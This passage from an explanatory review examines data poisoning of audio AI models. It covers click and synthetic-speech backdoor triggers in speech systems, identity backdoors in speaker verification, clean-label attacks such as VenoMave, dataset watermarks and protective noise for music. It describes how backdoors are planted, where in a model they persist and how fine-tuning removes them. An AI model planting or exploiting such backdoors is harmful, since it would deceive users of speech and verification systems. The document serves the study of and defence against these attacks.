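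With WavLM as the encoder, the attack succeeded on 99.20% of triggered inputs for transcription, 99.26% for emotion recognition, and 93% to 96% for gender and age recognition. Fortier and colleagues counted only inputs whose true answer differed from the one the attacker wanted. Accuracy on clean speech hardly changed except for gender, where it fell from 98.12% to 94.03%. Three other encoders were about as vulnerable in the transcription and emotion tests, with success rates from 90.76% to 99.41%.

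For transcription, neither a single click nor three in a row had any effect, but clicks spread over the whole recording at random intervals of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds worked. This makes sense if the model writes each part of a transcript largely from the sound near it, because a false transcript has to replace everything the person said. Changing a single answer about a speaker's mood may take only one click.

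To locate the backdoor, the team trained some parts on poisoned data and held the others fixed in a clean state. They also took an encoder from a fully poisoned system, froze it, and trained the other parts on clean data. The attack succeeded at these rates:

| Parts exposed to poisoned data | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, connector and adapters | 99.20% | 99.26% |
| Encoder only | 95.88% | 100% |
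| Connector only | 59.00% | 95.88% |
| Adapters only | 0% | 49.56% |
| Connector and adapters, with a clean encoder | 90.95% | 93.09% |
| Encoder only, with the other parts then trained on clean data | 0% | 99.85% |

Only the encoder could learn both backdoors almost perfectly by itself. However, the connector and adapters together still learned them more than 90% of the time when the encoder was clean, so a developer who screened only the encoder could miss a backdoor elsewhere.

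The last row matters most to developers who download an encoder and train the rest of the system themselves. In that setting, the emotion backdoor survived and the transcription backdoor disappeared. A likely reason is that the poisoned encoder makes speech with a click look like angry speech, so any later part will classify it as anger. The encoder probably can't encode "This is a malicious sentence." in the same way, and the later parts never learned to output that sentence because they were trained only on clean data.

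As a defence, Fortier and colleagues took the system with the poisoned encoder and fine-tuned it on clean recordings. When they adjusted only the last 15 of the encoder's 24 layers on a clean copy of the original emotion dataset, the attack still succeeded 95.44% of the time. Adjusting all the layers reduced this to 19.12%, fairly close to the 13.78% of clips that an unpoisoned model wrongly labels as angry, and accuracy on clean speech was 69.15%. Fine-tuning on a different emotion dataset also removed the backdoor, even when they left the early layers unchanged, but accuracy on the original dataset fell to between 21% and 23%. So the defence works if the developer has recordings that are certainly clean and is able to retrain the whole encoder. A developer who had such recordings for the same task might prefer to train on them from the start.

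### Triggers made by a speech synthesiser

*Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* used a short piece of synthetic speech as the trigger. A text-to-speech program can produce any amount of it in a consistent voice, so the attacker doesn't need recording equipment or a willing speaker. The snippet was a tenth as long as the average recording. The researchers mixed it in near the end and labelled the altered recordings "angry".

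They tested the attack on four public datasets and fine-tuned four speech encoders on each. ANAD contains natural Arabic speech with three emotions. The other three contain acted speech: CaFE in French with seven emotions, CASIA in Mandarin with six, and the JL Corpus in English with ten. Poisoning rates went from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

The study claims high success at low poisoning rates, but its main results are for a rate of 60%, which is not low. At that rate, success varied by encoder from 88% to 100% on ANAD (average about 96%), 62% to 88% on CaFE (about 75%), 66% to 88% on the JL Corpus (about 79%), and 38% to 56% on CASIA (about 47%). The study's text gives averages up to six points higher than its table supports, and overstates all four.

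On the JL Corpus, the attack on the most vulnerable encoder exceeded 80% success at a poisoning rate of about 40%. Across all datasets and encoders, at rates up to 60%, average clean accuracy fell from 86.99% to 84.63%, and the largest drop was from 77.1% to 67.6%. When the researchers poisoned every recording in the JL Corpus, attack success exceeded 90%, but clean accuracy fell to between 22% and 29%, which makes the model close to the broken one that outputs "open" for every input.

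The success rates call for some caution because, by the study's definition, they include test recordings that really are angry, so part of the success would occur without any backdoor. ANAD has only three emotions, so this part could be large there. Another result is hard to explain. For one encoder on CaFE, a clean model classified triggered speech correctly 81.4% of the time, averaged over the seven emotions, while the poisoned model did so only 2.0% of the time. If the poisoned model had always answered "angry", it would have been right about the angry recordings and averaged about 14%. The trigger clearly disrupted the model, but it may not always have made the model answer "angry", as the attacker intended.

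The study calls the trigger imperceptible but reports no listening test. It also reports no test through a loudspeaker and no defence. It is fairer to conclude that synthetic speech can serve as a trigger if the attacker controls a large part of a small dataset. The component study's attack succeeded more often on emotion recognition with a poisoning rate of 8.3%, though its click was probably much easier to hear.

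### Passing as someone else

Speaker identification matches a voice to one of the speakers the model learned in training. Speaker verification, which a bank might use on the telephone, checks whether a caller's voice matches a recording the customer made when enrolling. That customer usually wasn't in the training data, so a poisoner can't simply label altered clips with the customer's name.

*Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) found that ordinary backdoor methods cannot be applied directly to speaker verification. Its attack therefore groups training speakers with similar voices and gives each group its own trigger, a sound chosen in advance. An unknown customer's voice probably resembles one of the groups, so one of the triggers should get the attacker accepted. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based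 on Siamese Network*, tried to plant a single identity that the model would accept as any enrolled speaker. They report that the attack had a high success rate on two standard speech datasets and that normal verification remained accurate.

*MASTERKEY* (2023) also aims at universal access and tests it more broadly. The researchers poisoned 53 models and attacked each with 310 target speakers who had not been in the training data. They disguised the trigger as normal speech and built the distortions of real rooms into it. They tried the attack through a direct connection, over the air and over the telephone network, and consider it feasible in all three settings.

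The success of some attacks still depends partly on how closely the customer's voice resembles one in the training data. Fortier, Joshi and their co-authors extended their click triggers to verification by using the training speaker most similar to the target as a stand-in. The success rate reached 90% only when the two voices were highly similar. An attacker who does not know what the customer sounds like could not count on such a close match.

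### Music and other sounds

There is no known study of a backdoor in a music tagger or genre classifier. The nearest experiment is *SirenAttack* (2019), which used evasion rather than poisoning to attack two genre classifiers on GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 thirty-second excerpts in ten genres. JingleBack used effects from the electric guitar, and Yun and colleagues took triggers from the flute and oboe, but both added them to speech.

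There is also little research on other non-speech sounds. *Poisoned Acoustics* plants its trigger by drawing a small white square in one corner of the spectrogram, which corresponds to a brief high-pitched sound at the end of the clip. The paper assumes the attacker can edit the developer's labels or the code that makes the spectrograms. A person who uploads a recording can only change the waveform, so they would have to find a sound that produces the same square after the developer's processing.

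A backdoor in a genre classifier should be possible, since such a classifier learns from labelled spectrograms in much the same way as a command recogniser. Choosing the trigger would be harder, because clean songs that contain a similar sound would weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's target label. Koffas, Pajola and their co-authors picked effects that were unlikely to occur in recordings of spoken words, but distortion, chorus and phasing are common in music.

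Loudspeaker playback, however, might matter less for music models. A streaming service that sorts uploads by genre receives files, so an attacker could deliver the trigger without playing it in a room. The trigger would instead have to survive the service's compression, both in the poisoned training songs and in the song meant to activate the backdoor. Experiments with speech played over the air provide little evidence about whether it would.

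## What can poisoning do when every label is correct?

Most of the backdoors described so far depend on false labels. Clean-label poisoning changes only the sound. This can work because a model converts each recording into numbers, and a change that barely matters to a listener can alter those numbers a lot. Researchers first used clean-label poisoning to make a speech recogniser misrecognise one chosen recording, and then to make models less accurate in general. More recently, they have used it to mark a dataset so that its owner can show that someone trained a model on it.

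### One misheard recording

*VenoMave* (2020) presents what Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues call the first data-poisoning attack on speech recognition. The attacker picks one existing recording, such as a particular person saying "eight", and wants the trained recogniser to transcribe it as "nine". The attack uses no trigger, so the attacker plays the recording unaltered. The recogniser should still transcribe other people's "eight" correctly.

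The attack targets hybrid recognisers, which combine a neural network with a model of the vocabulary. The network takes one short frame of sound at a time and estimates which state it belongs to. Each state is one stretch of one word, and "nine" might have three. The vocabulary model then finds the most probable words for the whole series of states. The attacker therefore has to change the network's estimates for several frames in a row to turn "eight" into "nine".

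VenoMave first assigns each frame of the target recording to one of the states of the word "nine", giving more frames to the states that last longer in real recordings of it. For each state, it then selects training frames with that label and alters them.

How to alter them follows from a property of the network's last layer, which is linear. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the features of a frame, meaning the numbers that the earlier layers pass to the last one. The last layer prefers state $Z$ to some other state when $w\cdot\Phi(x)+b$ is positive, for weights $w$ and $b$ that it has learned. If that is true of each of $P$ poisoned frames, it is also true of their average:

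$$w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\Phi(x_p)\Big)+b=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big(w\cdot\Phi(x_p)+b\big)>0.$$

The attacker adjusts the poisoned frames until their average features match those of the target frame. Any last layer that assigns the correct label $Z$ to the poisoned frames must then assign $Z$ to the target frame too.

This is difficult because $\Phi$ is also learned from the poisoned data, and the attacker doesn't have the victim's network. Aghakhani and colleagues trained surrogate networks from scratch on the poisoned data, adjusted the poison to work against all of them, and repeated the process with new surrogates. The attack succeeded 43% of the time with one surrogate and 87% with eight.

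The second figure comes from 26 successes in 30 attempts on TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digits. Accuracy on ordinary test recordings was 97.84%, about one percentage point lower than without poison. To make the recogniser mishear one recording, the attacker altered an average of 25 seconds of audio out of more than four hours, or 0.17%. But those seconds were spread over about 388 recordings, or 4.5% of the 8,623 in the training set.

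The attack worked about as well when the victim used a different network, and when the attacker had none of the victim's clean recordings. Playing the target recording in simulated rooms reduced the success rate to between 33% and 73%. On Speech Commands, which has 35 words, the stated success rate of 80% would mean 12 successes in 15 attempts, but the individual results show 11.

Whether this counts as clean-label poisoning is debatable. In the altered frames, the noise was nearly as strong as the speech, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 2 dB. When 23 people transcribed poisoned recordings, 87% of the recordings got their original label, and the researchers concede that some of the rest can't be called clean-label. When they used psychoacoustic masking to keep the noise within 30 dB of the hearing threshold, the attack's success rate halved to 43% and listeners transcribed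 the recordings no more accurately. With a limit of 20 dB, the attack failed every time.

The networks in the digit experiments had about 100,000 parameters and a vocabulary of eleven words. Many recognisers now use a single network that converts sound directly to text. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks on such networks had received little attention. It adapts a clean-label backdoor from image research to one of them, the RNN-Transducer, in a system that works out what a speaker wants. No known study has repeated VenoMave's attack on a recogniser trained on thousands of hours of speech.

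### Making a model less accurate

If people want to discourage companies from training on their voices, they might try to make the resulting model worse. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *WaveFuzz*, designed a perturbation for this purpose. It targets a standard set of speech features called MFCCs, which condense a mel spectrogram into a few numbers per frame. For a recording $x$ with features $M(x)$, they look for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

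$$\min_{\delta}\; -\lVert M(x+\delta)-M(x)\rVert+\alpha\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

The first term pushes the features away from their original values, the second keeps the perturbation small, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The person protecting the recording doesn't need to know which network the company will train, as long as that network uses MFCCs or similar features.

WaveFuzz did the most damage when a developer fine-tuned an existing model on poisoned recordings. At the highest poisoning rate, 10%, accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points across three models. When the developer trained from scratch at the same rate, accuracy fell by an average of 6.1 points, which leaves a usable model.

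Even the smaller effect is somewhat uncertain. A command recogniser trained from scratch lost 6.6 points of accuracy with 10% of its data poisoned and 5.2 points with only 0.5%, so twenty times as much poison made little difference. Random noise of similar strength lowered the same model's accuracy by 2.3 and 0.8 points, which suggests that WaveFuzz does more harm than noise alone. But in one test random noise made a speaker recogniser 2.8 points more accurate, so differences of a few points could be chance. WaveFuzz had almost no effect on Kaldi, a more sophisticated speech recogniser, whose word error rate fell by 0.29 points with 0.5% of the data poisoned and rose by 0.42 points with 10%.

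In their survey, Kapoor and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible, but the listening test doesn't support this. Twenty volunteers judged 59.5% of the altered commands normal, compared with 94.5% of the originals, though they still understood about 90% of the words. Most of the command recordings had a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 to 8 dB, which means the noise had roughly half the amplitude of the speech.

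Zhang and Huang (2024) took nearly the opposite approach in *HiddenSpeaker*, using error-minimising noise. They keep a trained speaker model fixed and adjust the noise in each recording to make its speaker easier for that model to identify. A new model trained on these recordings can reduce its loss by learning the noise, so it learns less about the voices.

They tested this on speaker verification and measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the real speaker. Guessing would give 50%. Four networks had rates of about 5% when trained on clean recordings from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity speech, and 22% to 29% when trained on protected ones. Random noise raised the rate to no more than 6%. Noise computed on one network also raised the error rates of the other three, to between 23% and 26%.

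The effect is much larger than that of WaveFuzz, but the researchers protected every one of the 148,641 training recordings. If only one of the 1,211 speakers protected their voice, the model could still learn verification in general from the others. The training was also unusually favourable to the noise, because the researchers cut each recording at a fixed position and left data augmentation to future work. Developers routinely use augmentation, which randomly alters recordings during training, for this task. Adding a penalty for audible changes to the optimisation raised the signal-to-noise ratio from about 22 to 26.5 dB, but the noise still had about a twentieth of the speech's amplitude, and there was no listening test.

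Error-minimising noise came from image research. According to Li and colleagues, some researchers then tried to make the noise survive stronger training methods, while others looked for ways to make protected data learnable again. Researchers later adapted the idea to music.

### Proving that someone used a dataset

A dataset's owner may be willing to let a model train on the recordings if they can later prove that it did. Proving this is called dataset ownership verification. One way to do it is to plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to part of the dataset. A suspect model that responds to the trigger was probably trained on the dataset. But this leaves an exploitable weakness in every model trained on the data, including those of honest users. It may also lead to false accusations, because a trigger can disturb a model that was never trained on the dataset.

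*Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2025) avoids both problems by adapting data taggants, a method for images. The owner makes a few secret sounds, called keys, that resemble nothing in the dataset, and gives each one a random label. Without adding the keys to the dataset, the owner then alters a small part of it so that a model trained on it will give the keys those labels.

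The researchers make a key by filling a square grid with random values, stretching it to the size of a mel spectrogram, and converting it into sound. This sound doesn't correspond to any real recording, so the model's output for it should hardly matter to honest users.

#### Replacing training with a single step

In the notation used earlier, $J$ is the loss and $f(x;\theta)$ the output of a model with parameters $\theta$. The owner has $N$ recordings and $K$ keys and looks for perturbations $\delta_i$, written together as $\Delta$, that solve

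$$\min_{\Delta}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J\big(f(x_k^{\text{key}};\theta(\Delta)),\,y_k^{\text{key}}\big),$$

where

$$\theta(\Delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

This is a two-level problem. At the lower level, the developer trains a model on the altered dataset. At the upper level, the owner chooses alterations that will make the trained model give the right answers to the keys. $\delta_i$ is zero for every recording that isn't poisoned.

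Solving this directly is impractical. The developer's final parameters result from many thousands of training steps, so the owner would have to retrain the model for every small change to $\Delta$ or trace the change's effect through every step. The developer also starts from random parameters that the owner doesn't know.

Gradient alignment considers just one training step. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let $g_{\text{poison}}$ be the sum of the gradients for a group of poisoned recordings with their correct labels. With a step size of $\eta$, these recordings change the parameters to

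$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\, g_{\text{poison}}.$$

Let $g_{\text{key}}$ be the gradient for one key with its secret label. If the step is small, the loss on that key becomes approximately

$$J_{\text{key}}(\theta')\approx J_{\text{key}}(\theta)-\eta\, g_{\text{key}}\cdot g_{\text{poison}}.$$

The dot product of the two gradients equals $\lVert g_{\text{key}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{poison}}\rVert\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. If the cosine is positive, the step lowers the loss on the key, even though the developer trains only on the dataset. If the cosine is 1, the poisoned recordings move the parameters in the same direction as training on the key would.

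So the owner trains a surrogate on the clean dataset, keeps its parameters $\theta_A$ fixed, and looks for perturbations that solve

$$\max_{\Delta}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\Big(\nabla_{\theta}J\big(f(x_k^{\text{key}};\theta_A),y_k^{\text{key}}\big),\;\sum_{j\in S_k}\nabla_{\theta}J\big(f(x_j+\delta_j;\theta_A),y_j\big)\Big).$$

Here $S_k$ is a set of recordings whose correct label is the one assigned to key $k$. If a key has the secret label "left", the owner alters recordings of people saying "left", and their labels stay correct. Bouaziz and colleagues give a formula that minimises the cosine, but they describe and draw aligned gradients, so the formula is presumably a mistake.

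The method now needs only one trained model, but it relies on an approximation. It aligns the gradients at $\theta_A$, while the developer's model starts from different parameter values and passes through many others during training. Only an experiment can show whether the gradients are also aligned at those values.

#### Ten keys

Bouaziz and colleagues tested the method on Speech Commands and on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, using AST, a transformer that classifies spectrograms. They poisoned 1% of each dataset and used ten keys. They trained the suspect model from a new random start and repeated each experiment five times. The training included common augmentations, such as blanking out parts of the spectrogram and mixing recordings.

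Their test counts how many keys receive their secret labels. The labels were drawn at random, so an innocent model can only match them by luck, whatever it makes of the strange sounds. With 35 possible words, its first guess for each key is right with probability 1/35. The probability of at least $t$ correct first guesses out of ten is

$$\sum_{z=t}^{10}\binom{10}{z}\Big(\frac{1}{35}\Big)^{z}\Big(\frac{34}{35}\Big)^{10-z}.$$

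An innocent model gets no key right 74.8% of the time, one right 22.0% of the time, and two right 2.9% of the time. It gets three or more right about 0.24% of the time, so an owner who treats three correct answers as proof would falsely accuse roughly one innocent developer in 400. Six or more correct answers would occur by chance about once in ten million tests. The owner can also count a key as correct if its label is among the model's first $k$ guesses, which changes the chance of a lucky match from $1/35$ to $k/35$. The owner should choose $k$ and the threshold before looking at the answers, because picking the most incriminating combination afterwards would make false accusations more likely.

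On Speech Commands the p-value, the probability that an innocent model would do at least as well, was as low as $10^{-25}$ when the five repeats were combined. A single model that got all ten first guesses right would have a p-value of about $4\times10^{-16}$, so no single test of first guesses could reach $10^{-25}$. Five runs with p-values of about $6\times10^{-7}$ each would be enough to produce the combined figure. An owner usually has one suspect model, so the p-value from a single run is the relevant one, and $6\times10^{-7}$ would still be strong evidence.

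The test detected every model trained on the marked Speech Commands data, except with one coarse type of key. Results on ESC-50 were similar, and accuracy on ordinary recordings did not measurably fall on either dataset.

The average signal-to-noise ratio on Speech Commands was above 55 dB, meaning the perturbation had less than a five-hundredth of the amplitude of the speech. Even so, the researchers could hear artefacts in some recordings. Their optimisation did not include a measure of audibility, and they recommend adding one.

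The biggest limitation is that the owner and suspect used the same model architecture, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mark would work on a different kind of network. The suspect also trained only on the marked dataset. Mixing in a hundred times as much other audio would dilute the poisoned share to 0.01%, and the experiment didn't test whether the mark would survive that. The researchers also didn't test a generator. Their method needs a model that takes in audio and returns labels from a known list, while a text-to-music system takes in text and returns audio. A record company could use the method to check a genre classifier but would need a different test for a generator such as Suno.

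#### A mark for voice datasets

In *AUDIO WATERMARK*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested more architectures. They mark voice datasets by using a generative model to change the style of some recordings, while keeping the labels correct. They vary the style so that there is no fixed pattern for a developer to find. A model trained on the marked data learns to recognise speakers in these unusual styles, and the dataset owner tests for that ability. To make the mark work on unknown models, the researchers optimise the watermark generator against a model trained to counteract it.

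They report a 95% verification success rate and almost no loss of ordinary accuracy in tests with two datasets and ten speaker-recognition models. The mark also survived all eight attack scenarios they tried. This is better evidence than the taggants experiment that a mark can work on an unfamiliar model. However, the success rate only measures how often the owner catches a guilty developer. A court would also ask how often the owner would accuse an innocent one, since an unmarked model might happen to handle unusual styles well. With taggants, because the labels are random, the owner can calculate the risk of a false accusation without knowing anything about the suspect model.

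### Do watermarks survive in a music generator?

An owner can watermark music and then look for the watermark in what a generator produces. Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, fine-tuned two copies of the smallest MusicGen on about 4,300 ten-second clips, one on clean clips and the other on a set that included watermarked ones. They then had both models continue the openings of 200 other clips, all watermarked. If a watermark detector could distinguish the two models' continuations, the watermark had affected what the second model learned.

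Simple tones added to the training clips carried over into the model's output, and the effect was easier to detect when a larger share of clips was marked. Even tones that people can't hear gave promising results. MusicGen's sampling rate is too low for ultrasound, so inaudible tones have to fit in a narrow band below 20 hertz. A developer could remove them with an ordinary filter.

AudioSeal, a neural watermark designed to be inaudible, did not carry over to the model's output. Epple and colleagues suspect that MusicGen's codec removes it, because the codec drops any perturbation too weak to change a token. When they applied AudioSeal several times to the same clip, the watermark became detectable in the model's output but also easier to hear.

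A rights holder could not simply repeat this test on a commercial generator, because it relied on comparison with an identical model trained on clean data. The researchers also fine-tuned on a collection about a thousand times smaller than MusicGen's original training set, so the marked clips had far more influence than one artist's songs would in a large training set. Bouaziz and colleagues mention other research in which watermarks carried over from a fully watermarked dataset to a generator, but they note that such watermarks offer no systematic way to identify a model trained on the data.

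### Testing songs that carry no mark

All these marks have to be in the recordings before a developer collects them. For music that has already been released, the alternative is membership inference, which involves no poisoning and looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular recording. It works only if the model behaves differently on its training examples than on similar music, for instance by reproducing parts of them.

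Early attempts to identify the pieces a music model was trained on did poorly. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (Chow, Samiullah and colleagues, 2025) tested two attacks on MuseGAN, an older model that generates notes instead of sound. One attack used the model's internal score of how real a piece looks, and the other measured how close the model's output came to a given piece. Both were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. The researchers then trained a model for ten times as long on a tenth of the collection, to encourage it to memorise. The first attack now correctly picked out about 11% of the training pieces. The researchers call this worse than before, but training pieces made up only about 10% of the material, so the result was again close to chance. They had limited computing resources, and they acknowledge that their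 distance measure may not suit music.

*Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results for sound. An earlier study performed near chance on individual tracks with AudioLDM2, a large open generator, but did better with a smaller model and when it pooled evidence from many tracks. This suggests that a record label with a big catalogue may be able to show that a generator trained on it, even if nobody can prove it for a single song.

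Liu and colleagues report up to 98.6% accuracy in detecting whether a music generator was trained on a particular track. They use software to caption the track, give the caption to the suspect generator, and compare the output with the track. A classifier trained on other generators then classifies the match as close enough to indicate training or not.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the classifier could score well by recognising AI-generated audio rather than detecting whether a song was in the training data. The songs known to be in the training data were existing tracks from public music datasets. The researchers used an AI system to generate the other group from captions of these songs, so that both groups would have the same genres and instruments. In a preliminary check, an AI model rated the similarity between song and output at 7.44 out of 10 for the training songs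 and 6.94 for the others, a small gap given the classifier's 98.6% accuracy. A better test would use human recordings in both groups, some released after the generator was trained.

Even if the best reported false-positive rate of 1.9% is accurate, a label with a large catalogue could make many false accusations, about 19 for every 1,000 songs it checked that a company had never used. *Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation* (2026) focuses on low false-positive rates, and reports better detection there than standard attacks on MusicLDM and on DiffWave, a diffusion model that generates waveforms. But methods that examine a diffusion model's intermediate states need access to the model itself, as Liu and colleagues point out, and companies such as Suno and Udio don't give outsiders that access.

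## How does added noise make music hard for a model to learn?

Many musicians would rather stop a model from learning from their songs than use a watermark to help prove afterwards that it did. Researchers have tried to prevent learning with two main kinds of protective perturbation. Error-minimising noise makes the music so easy to predict that training on it hardly changes the model. Feature shifting alters a track so that the numbers a model extracts from it resemble those of a different track.

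### Music that is too easy to predict

Making a song harder to predict could increase its influence on a model, because the model's parameters change most when its predictions are poor.

Suppose a language model over codec tokens gives the correct next token a probability of 0.2. Its loss is $-\ln 0.2$, or 1.61. If a perturbation raises the probability to 0.95, the loss drops to 0.05. The gradient shrinks as well. The model first gives each possible token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If $z$ is the score of the correct token and $p$ its probability,

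$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z}=p-1.$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct answer's score is $-0.8$ when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.2, and $-0.05$ when the probability is 0.95. Training therefore pushes the score up one sixteenth as hard at 0.95 as at 0.2, and the changes to the rest of the network shrink roughly in proportion.

HarmonyCloak, a tool from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville and Lehigh University, applies this idea to instrumental music. Li and colleagues, whose survey lists no other method made for music, give its objective as

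$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\epsilon}\;-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T} f_\theta\big(x_t \mid x_{t-1}+\delta_{t-1},\dots,x_{t-k}+\delta_{t-k}\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the music at step $t$, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\epsilon$ limits its strength, and $k$ is the number of earlier steps the model sees. The function $f_\theta$ gives the probability of the next step. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the formula adds up the same kind of loss as in the example, over the whole piece.

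The survey calls the model pretrained, yet the formula also adjusts its parameters $\theta$. Some versions of error-minimising noise alternate between training a surrogate and adjusting the noise. Another version uses less compute by keeping a trained surrogate fixed, as HiddenSpeaker did for speech. The formula also adds noise only to the earlier steps and leaves the step to be predicted clean. A published song has noise throughout, so a developer's model would have to predict noisy music from noisy music. In MusicGen, the perturbation would also pass through the codec, where it could change the correct tokens or be removed by rounding.

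A model trained from scratch at first gives all 2,048 tokens in a table about the same probability, so its loss is about $\ln 2048$, or 7.62, whether or not the song contains noise. The loss can only become small once the model has learned to use the noise to predict what comes next. If the noise is easier to learn than harmony or rhythm, the loss falls early, and training then does little to teach the model the music. This explanation fits classifiers well because they are tested on clean recordings, which lack the noise. But a generator continues from its own output, so it might reproduce the noise and go on using it.

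The Actuaries Institute's *Untrainable*, a second-hand source, describes how HarmonyCloak hides its noise. The tool divides a song into slices of about 10 milliseconds and finds the strongest frequency in each, or the loudest note if the song is a MIDI file, which stores notes instead of sound. It then uses psychoacoustic masking to decide how much noise each slice can hide, and always keeps the noise softer than the music. MusicGen's codec encodes 20 milliseconds of audio at a time, so two slices with different noise limits would share one set of tokens.

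New Atlas' *HarmonyCloak slips silent poison into music to corrupt AI copies* describes the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained MusicLM, Google's text-to-music generator, on clean music and on protected versions of the same music, then asked both models for an indie rock track. The model trained on clean music produced a serviceable song, while the one trained on protected music produced something close to random noise. The comparison uses a single pair of clips and includes no model trained on music with ordinary noise of the same strength, so a listener can't tell how much optimising the noise contributed.

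HarmonyCloak can tune its noise to one model or to several at once. New Atlas reports that noise tuned to one model works better and survives MP3 compression, while noise tuned to several is meant to work even on models that don't exist yet. But Li and colleagues warn that noise computed on a surrogate model may lose its effect when the real model is different, and musicians can't test it on future models.

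A low loss doesn't by itself show that the protection works. *When Noise Lowers The Loss* (2026) injected noise into music and measured how this changed the loss of trained MusicGen models with 300 million to 3.3 billion parameters. The music consisted of 20 songs from MusicGen's training data, 140 pieces generated by the smallest model, and 78 classical pieces. Short bursts of noise made almost no difference, but longer ones lowered the loss for every model and every kind of music, even though the noise hadn't been optimised to protect anything. The experiment didn't involve training, so it can't show whether such noise would hinder learning. It does show that researchers need to examine what a trained model generates as well as its loss.

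### Music that resembles a different track

Jian Liu is the lead developer of HarmonyCloak, according to kill switch's *how to poison AI music scrapers* (2025). Liu also leads work on a second tool, MusicShield, which shifts a song's features towards those of a target track. According to MusicShield's project page, HarmonyCloak protects songs only against training, while MusicShield also hinders editing, needs fewer resources to run and transfers better between models.

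The tool searches a library of copyright-free music for a target track that sounds similar to the original, as measured by the audio network OpenL3, but that a genre classifier assigns to a different genre. Presumably, the similar sound allows a weaker perturbation to produce the shift, and the different genre makes the result more misleading. For a folk song with a quiet acoustic guitar, a suitable target might be a classical guitar piece.

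The project page describes the optimisation only in words. A standard way to write this kind of problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\big\lVert \phi\big(T(x+\delta)\big)-\phi(x_{\text{target}})\big\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $\phi$ extracts the features and $T$ is a randomly chosen change to the audio, such as a shift in pitch. Averaging over many such changes favours perturbations that survive them. MusicShield optimises against pitch shifting, equalisation, added noise, and MP3, AAC and OGG compression. To keep the perturbation hard to hear, it relies on a masking model. Whether a developer could remove it on purpose is a harder question than whether it survives ordinary processing.

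Whether added noise makes a song hard to learn depends largely on which features it changes. If a shielded folk song still sounds the same after passing through MusicGen's codec, its tokens still contain the song, even if a genre classifier now labels it classical. Anyone could check this by listening, since the codec is open. *Audio Data Defenses* (Barnett, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) targets the encoder directly, adding noise that distorts the compressed version of a recording while changing the recording itself as little as possible. In small experiments, this protected recordings against voice cloning and against generators that extend a piece of music. Both are cases of evasion, where the noise disrupts a model that has already been trained, so the results don't show how it would affect training.

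MusicShield's tests cover both editing and training. In the editing test, the researchers gave a song to an already trained generator with a prompt such as "Rock Music with Drums & Guitars", and the shield was meant to pull the result towards the target track. In the training test, they trained each of four generators on either the original or the shielded version of FMA-small, a subset of the Free Music Archive dataset with 8,000 thirty-second clips. The generators were MusicLM, MusicGen, Jasco (a Meta model that can follow chords and drum patterns) and Riffusion (a diffusion model that generates spectrograms). This is a good range because it includes both token and diffusion models.

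The project page has audio examples but no measurements, and no known published paper gives any. The examples also can't be used to compare models, because each of the four prompts belongs to a different model. The page's statement that MusicShield withstands "adaptive countermeasures" is therefore still only its developers' claim. Music Business Worldwide's *Symphonic partners with ArtyShield to give artists tools that protect their music* reports that the developers now offer the tool commercially.

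In the training test, the researchers shifted all 8,000 clips towards the same track, whereas a musician using the tool would choose a suitable target for each song. They call this a practical way to test the tool at scale. Every example therefore pushed the model in the same direction, which should make the effect unusually strong.

### Noise aimed at the labels

Some tools add noise meant to make a developer's software mislabel music. One is Poisonify, which makes a classifier misidentify the instruments in a song. Benn Jordan, a musician and YouTuber, presented it in his video *The Art of Poison-Pilling Music Files*, which yewknee's *Poison-pilling Music Files* (2025) recommended.

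This could affect a generator if the developer uses such a classifier to write captions. A guitar track captioned "flute" would teach the model to associate the sound of a guitar with the wrong word. But the model would still receive almost the same guitar sound and could learn the style of playing from it. The noise would also have to fool the developer's classifier, which may differ from the one Jordan used.

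*End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification* described this kind of attack on instrument classifiers in 2020, though the music technology site CDM later called the attack novel, as far as its writer knew. *MAIA* (2025), which develops its own attack on music classifiers, cites earlier work that both fooled instrument classifiers and manipulated music recommendations by changing the waveform. Streaming services may use instrument recognition to decide whom to recommend a song to, so a folk singer whose guitar is misclassified as a flute could lose listeners.

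Poisonify is also slow. According to AI Musicpreneur's summary of the video, 18 seconds of audio take about two hours on two high-end graphics processors. At that speed, an album of twelve 3.4-minute tracks would take about 272 hours, or more than eleven days. The summary puts the electricity for an album at $40 to $150. If the two processors draw 900 watts between them, the album needs about 245 kilowatt-hours, so that range is consistent with electricity prices of 16 to 61 cents per kilowatt-hour. CDM reasonably describes the method as a proof of concept.

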